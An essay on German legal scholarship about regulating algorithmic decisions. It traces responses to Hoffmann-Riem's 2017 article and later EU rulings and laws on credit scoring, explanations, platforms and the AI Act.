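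Hoffmann-Riem proposes that accredited bodies or special authorities certify the terms of use that matter most to society. They would examine the terms before a firm applies them and later check how they have worked. Firms would have to hand over the necessary information. He leaves open whether certification should be compulsory or only encouraged, but wants sanctions for firms that evade a compulsory scheme. The proposal addresses the problem that users cannot negotiate terms, because experts would review them on users' behalf. But inspectors can learn little from the terms about how a ranking or pricing program behaves, so they would also have to test the running system, and repeat the test as it learns.

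**Protection by design.** The legislator sets requirements for the technology, and the manufacturer builds them in. For instance, a firm might have to label data with a permitted purpose and a deletion date before using the data or passing them on. Such protection still depends on inspections, because users can't see that a safeguard is missing, just as they can't see a hidden profile.

The European Commission and the Federal Cartel Office can already act against abuse of market power, and both have done so. But they cannot act beyond their own markets, and no competition law applies worldwide. Hoffmann-Riem criticises merger control for failing to stop large companies from buying innovative start-ups, and suggests letting authorities examine more of these purchases. Legislators could also give competitors and researchers access to certain non-personal data, and strengthen users' right to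 take their own data to another service.

He also supports a European Parliament proposal that would require providers to offer a fair and reasonable alternative, such as access for a fee, to users who refuse data processing that the service does not strictly need. An independent body should be able to check whether the offer is fair. This respects people who would rather give their data than money, but a fee could also make privacy unaffordable for poorer users. Much would therefore depend on what the independent body considers reasonable.

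Under the GDPR's version of regulated self-regulation, trade associations may draw up codes of conduct and submit them to the supervisory authority, which approves them if they offer sufficient safeguards. The Commission can declare a code valid throughout the EU. Firms know their technology better than officials do, so Hoffmann-Riem has good reason to use their knowledge, but the associations do not have to write a code.

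He does not trust companies to do this alone, because the large platforms' rules serve the firms' interests first and users' interests only when that helps the firms. In competition proceedings, for example, authorities have often closed a case after a company promised to change its conduct. This spares the authority a difficult trial, but a firm that expects such a settlement can exploit its power as far as possible in the meantime.

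State involvement does not solve every problem either. In 2014 the European Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links to outdated or incorrect information about people from its European search results. The ruling strengthened those people's rights but left Google to decide, in the first instance, what the public can find. Hoffmann-Riem considers this problematic for freedom of expression. Letting a platform apply the state's rules may also increase the power the state wanted to restrain.

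### Room for innovation

Scholz doubted that lawmakers could set detailed rules in advance when technology develops so fast, and recommended abstract principles instead. Hoffmann-Riem partly shares this concern. He suggests subsidies and protected spaces for experiments, and wants the state to ensure that society can reverse developments that turn out badly.

But he rejects the argument that data protection should be dropped because it hinders innovation. Principles such as collecting as little data as possible do conflict with big data, which works better with more data. He would adapt the principles to the use in question, provided that what replaces them protects people equally well.

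He also mentions "innovation forcing", in which the state prescribes a level of protection that existing technology may not yet reach. Companies must then invent a way to reach it or give up the planned use. This puts the burden on those who know the technology best. But officials may misjudge what is possible and prevent a use that would have done more good than harm. Large companies can also afford a failed attempt more easily than the small competitors he wants to help.

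## Where German scholars agree and differ, and what the law has since decided

### Who cites the article, and for what

The 2017 article entered the German debate within months, mostly through footnotes. Mario Martini, who holds a chair at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer, makes the most use of it, citing it in eight footnotes of *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* (2017). According to Martini, Hoffmann-Riem criticises the concept of consent from page 21 onwards, objects on pages 35 and 36 to the narrow reach of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, and discusses companies' voluntary commitments on page 39.

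Other authors mention the article only in passing, without showing what they think of it. Broemel and Pilniok (2020), in *Die digitale Gesellschaft als Herausforderung für das Recht in der Demokratie*, list it in their opening footnote with other works on how digitalization strains established legal doctrine. Martini (2019), in *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, a report for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, cites it for the growing importance of algorithms. Eifert (2020), in *Staatliche Verantwortung für KI-Infrastrukturen und Datensicherheit*, cites it with a "see also" where he describes how relentlessly software carries out its purpose. He remarks that a machine could punish every driver for every instance of speeding, though nobody really wants the police to do so.

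Thomas Hoeren and Maurice Niehoff of the University of Münster cited page 36 of Hoffmann-Riem's paper in 2018 when discussing decisions that software prepares and a human completes. The public lawyer Thomas Wischmeyer cited the same page on this subject in his chapter of the birthday volume that Eifert edited.

These authors differ from Hoffmann-Riem and from one another in what they propose, but none sets out to refute him or presents their proposals as a reply to him.

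### When a human only confirms the result

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by statute or made with the person's explicit consent. The scope of the right depends largely on the word "solely", because if software rejects a loan application and a bank employee clicks "OK", a human has formally made the decision.

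Hoeren and Niehoff, in *KI und Datenschutz*, cite page 36 on this case of mere confirmation. They argue that the click cannot count, because Article 22 would otherwise be useless, and that the employee has to engage with the content of the decision. In their view, it is also not enough for staff to correct the system during training, which they compare to maintenance. Wischmeyer adds that people tend to trust a machine's suggestion and leave a default unchanged, so software that officially only assists can end up deciding.

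Martini reads Article 22 more narrowly. He thinks it does not cover software that supports a human decision, and he cites Hoffmann-Riem as a fellow critic of this gap.

Despite this concern, Martini, like Hoeren and Niehoff, left credit agencies largely outside Article 22. They concluded that an agency only prepares a decision, because it calculates a score and sends it to a bank, which then decides. Hoeren and Niehoff reasoned that Article 22 protects people from automated decisions that ignore their individuality, but not from having someone calculate a probability about them.

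German scholars disagreed about section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which allows scoring if the method is scientifically recognised. Martini thought the section breached EU law, because lending is private business and the GDPR's exceptions for public tasks do not cover it. Hoeren and Niehoff answered this kind of argument by saying that a working economy is itself a public interest.

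In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected the view that credit agencies only prepare decisions (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete entries the applicant said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act, and the applicant sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

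The judges answered that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is poor. They also reasoned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's decision counted. Applicants could not demand an explanation from the agency, because it would not count as having made a decision, and the bank usually could not explain a score it had not calculated.

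The ruling largely meets the concern for which lawyers cite page 36, because the Court's test is how much the score matters in practice, not merely whether a human was involved. But the Court did not say how thoroughly an employee must check a result before the decision becomes a human one, and national courts can still disagree about what "strongly" means. The exceptions also remain, which is why Hoeren and Niehoff call the prohibition, taken alone, a blunt sword. Even so, a company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person demand human intervention, present their view and contest the decision.

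### What firms must disclose

The GDPR also entitles people affected by such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Earlier, in January 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled against a woman who demanded SCHUFA's formula, because the trade secret outweighed her interest. The lower court in Nuremberg had said that a person must be able to follow the calculation but need not be able to repeat it. Most commentators applied this to the GDPR as well. Hoeren and Niehoff were less sure that publishing a formula would do the company much harm, since a rival would also need the source code to turn it into working software.

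Their main argument concerns systems that learn. The original formula would be out of date, and a description of the training data would not reveal what the system had made of them. They found two technical methods more promising:

- Layer-wise relevance propagation traces a neural network's result backwards and marks what mattered. If the network has recognised a dog in a photograph, for example, the method may highlight the snout. In 2018 it worked mainly for images.
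- Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME) approximates the system's behaviour around a single decision. For a rejected loan it might name unemployment, debts and an entry at SCHUFA.

Hoeren and Niehoff conclude that firms should disclose the main criteria behind a decision, using the best method available at the time. Because the method only approximates how the decision was made, firms should also warn people that other factors, possibly discriminatory ones, may have played a part. This is an honest solution, but the warning is of little use to a rejected applicant, who learns that the explanation may be wrong but cannot check whether it is.

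Martini also opposes a general duty to publish code. He proposes a "digital package leaflet", like the one that comes with medicine, to explain an individual result in simple language. It would name the comparison groups, parameters and personal data used, with more detail where the risk of discrimination is greater. Unlike the GDPR's duty, it would not be limited to fully automated decisions. Only an authority or a court would see the code, if necessary in a confidential procedure. He wants more openness from services that select news. Those above a certain size should show the public how they choose and rank items and disclose conflicts of interest.

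Wischmeyer (2018) raises a more fundamental objection in *Regulierung intelligenter Systeme*. He argues that an individual right to an explanation, as its supporters imagine it, is neither feasible nor desirable. Human decisions can hardly ever be fully explained either. He would rather build organisations and procedures through which authorities and courts can review automated decisions.

He develops the comparison in his 2020 chapter on public administration, using the example of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded trial in which an avatar questions travellers while software searches their faces and answers for signs of lying. Nobody can say exactly why the software suspects a particular traveller. But a border guard who distrusts someone often cannot say why either, and may conceal a prejudice. That prejudice usually becomes visible only when somebody compares many of the guard's cases, which is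 also how researchers detect bias in software. Wischmeyer concedes that a traveller's lawyer can question the guard but not the software, and that humans can assume they broadly understand one another's reasoning.

Wischmeyer therefore treats full traceability in every case as an ideal to work towards, and criticises the constitutional court of the Saarland for making it a strict rule. In July 2019 that court ruled on a type of speed camera that deleted its raw data after each measurement. The national metrology institute had tested and approved the device, but the court held that drivers must be able to check the individual measurement. Wischmeyer would let the legislature decide for each field when testing the whole system is enough.

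His argument is persuasive for finding bias, which no single explanation can reveal, but less so for someone whose loan application failed because of another person's debt. An audit may confirm that the system is right 98 times out of 100, but this applicant needs to know that the debt counted against him so that he can have the mistake corrected.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided in favour of an individual right to an explanation (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that the customer could not afford it. The agency would not adequately explain how it had reached this result. The judges held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated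 formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency could instead show, for example, how far different data would have led to a different result.

The Court also held that a company which believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not rule out access in advance whenever a business secret is at stake.

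On content, the judgment comes close to what Hoeren and Niehoff proposed, and its confidential review resembles Martini's. It went against Wischmeyer on whether the right exists, but it depends on the kind of competent authorities and courts he called for. His doubts about feasibility also remain relevant, since explaining a credit score is probably easier than explaining a large neural network.

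The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that covers decisions humans make with the help of AI as well as fully automated ones. A person seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring or recruitment, can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This addresses the gap that Martini and Hoffmann-Riem criticised in 2017, though only for the uses the act lists.

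### Data protection or a wider law

All these rights protect a person whose data somebody has processed. Hoffmann-Riem considers this too narrow a basis for a law of algorithmic systems.

Martini agrees that consent fails, and puts more weight on convenience. Even people who value their privacy do not read pages of terms, because reading takes time and the service is useful immediately. He concludes that data protection must also defend a collective good, and that the state should examine declarations of consent more strictly instead of leaving this to users.

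Martini also looks beyond data protection. Someone who lives in Berlin's Neukölln district may get worse credit terms than an equally solvent person in Charlottenburg. Germany's equal treatment statute covers only certain areas of life, such as employment, education and everyday mass transactions, so he suggests extending it to unequal treatment between private parties that results from algorithmic analysis. He would also make firms publish an assessment of the risks to all fundamental rights. The impact assessment under the GDPR is largely limited to personal data, and firms need not publish it.

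Like Hoffmann-Riem, Broemel and Pilniok find that big data does not fit a data protection law built around planned uses. They say the doctrine's problems were already visible before big data made them worse. They would still keep informational self-determination, but they follow the Hamburg public law scholar Hans-Heinrich Trute in seeing it as part of a broader self-determination in communication. The right would then secure a person's influence on how others communicate with and about them.

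Wischmeyer argues that many rules, from the constitution to product liability, already regulate artificial intelligence, and that lawyers should ask how these rules apply and which of them need changing. Eifert likewise thinks the law already has many tools for dealing with risky innovations. Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann, also a public lawyer, doubts that a single regime is possible except at a very abstract level, because so much depends on a system's purpose and setting. She takes this general position in *Staatliche oder private Algorithmenregulierung?* (2020), a lecture without footnotes.

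Hans Peter Bull, who was writing about administration by machines in the 1960s, is also cautious. Broemel and Pilniok cite him as reluctant to assume too quickly that digitalization fundamentally changes the knowledge on which legislators rely. His remark concerns lawmaking, not Hoffmann-Riem's article, but it is a useful check on claims of upheaval. Article 22, for example, differs only marginally from a provision in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, yet the Court of Justice could apply it to modern credit scoring by interpretation.

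Nearly all the scholars want to use more than data protection law, so they disagree less than their starting points suggest. The EU has since kept the GDPR and added two broader laws. The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers online platforms and other intermediaries, and the AI Act covers AI systems in many sectors, whether or not they process personal data. The AI Act also grades its duties by risk. Martini had recommended a graded system in 2019, arguing that identical rules would be easy to introduce but would not fit such different applications.

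### How much to leave to firms

Few of these authors defend voluntary commitments. Martini, who cites page 39 of Hoffmann-Riem's article on this point, says digital companies often use them as a fig leaf. His example is the European Commission's attempt to get Facebook to deal with insults and racist posts through self-regulation.

Martini nevertheless wants to use the companies' knowledge, and proposes self-regulation "with teeth", modelled on the German corporate governance code for listed companies. A commission of experts writes that code, and a statute requires companies to declare each year whether they follow it and to explain any departure. Martini would have a commission of elected representatives from various groups write a similar code for algorithms. A false declaration could lead to a fine. For especially sensitive uses, he also proposes an official check before the software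 goes into service and continued supervision afterwards. He wants consumer associations and competitors to be able to take action against unlawful systems.

Eifert offers a more cooperative instrument, the regulatory sandbox, which several European countries use for financial services. A firm with a new product, such as automated investment advice, applies to the supervisory authority and agrees with it on the conditions of a limited test. The authority may relax some licensing requirements, but customer protection rules generally still apply. Officials learn about the technology, and small firms find it easier to enter the market.

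Spiecker gen. Döhmann explains why markets will not solve the problem on their own. The firm that uses an algorithmic system benefits from it, while other people supply the data and bear part of the cost. Customers also know far less than the firm about how the system decides. But she finds that the state has many legal reasons to regulate and is hardly ever legally obliged to. Eifert is similarly wary of deriving detailed rules directly from the constitution. Both positions fit Hoffmann-Riem's wide mandate for the state only if that mandate leaves most choices to parliament.

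The EU legislature has since made some of these choices in the Digital Services Act. All but the smallest platforms must state in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems (the software that selects and orders content) and any options users have to change those parameters. Platforms must also give reasons when they restrict a post or lower its ranking because they consider it illegal or contrary to their terms. This improves on the position after the German Facebook judgment of 2021. Platforms still need not notify users individually about ordinary ranking by expected popularity.

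Stricter duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one version that does not use profiling. Every year they must assess systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and elections, and take measures against them. Independent auditors examine their compliance, and approved researchers can obtain data. The Commission can impose fines of up to six per cent of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it imposed its first fine under the act, 120 million euros, on X for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

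This closely resembles what Hoffmann-Riem calls regulated self-regulation. But it lets the firm describe the danger first, and the firm pays its auditors. Risks to public debate will be particularly hard to establish when even large experiments find small effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that users who leave the ranked feed keep following the accounts they discovered there, so the option without profiling may also help less than it seems to.

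The AI Act deals with steering more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A shop that nudges a customer towards expensive boots will rarely meet all these conditions, so most of the everyday steering Hoffmann-Riem describes remains lawful under this provision.

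For high-risk systems, the act requires risk management, suitable data, records of the system's operation and effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be made aware of the tendency to trust it too much, a problem Wischmeyer illustrates with the employee who clicks "OK". High-risk systems include software for credit scoring, recruitment and parts of police work, and systems intended to influence how people vote, but not news feeds in general. In most of these fields, providers assess their own compliance before they sell the system, whereas Martini wanted an official check.

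These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a loan applicant with a poor score has to rely mainly on the GDPR and the two rulings of the Court of Justice.
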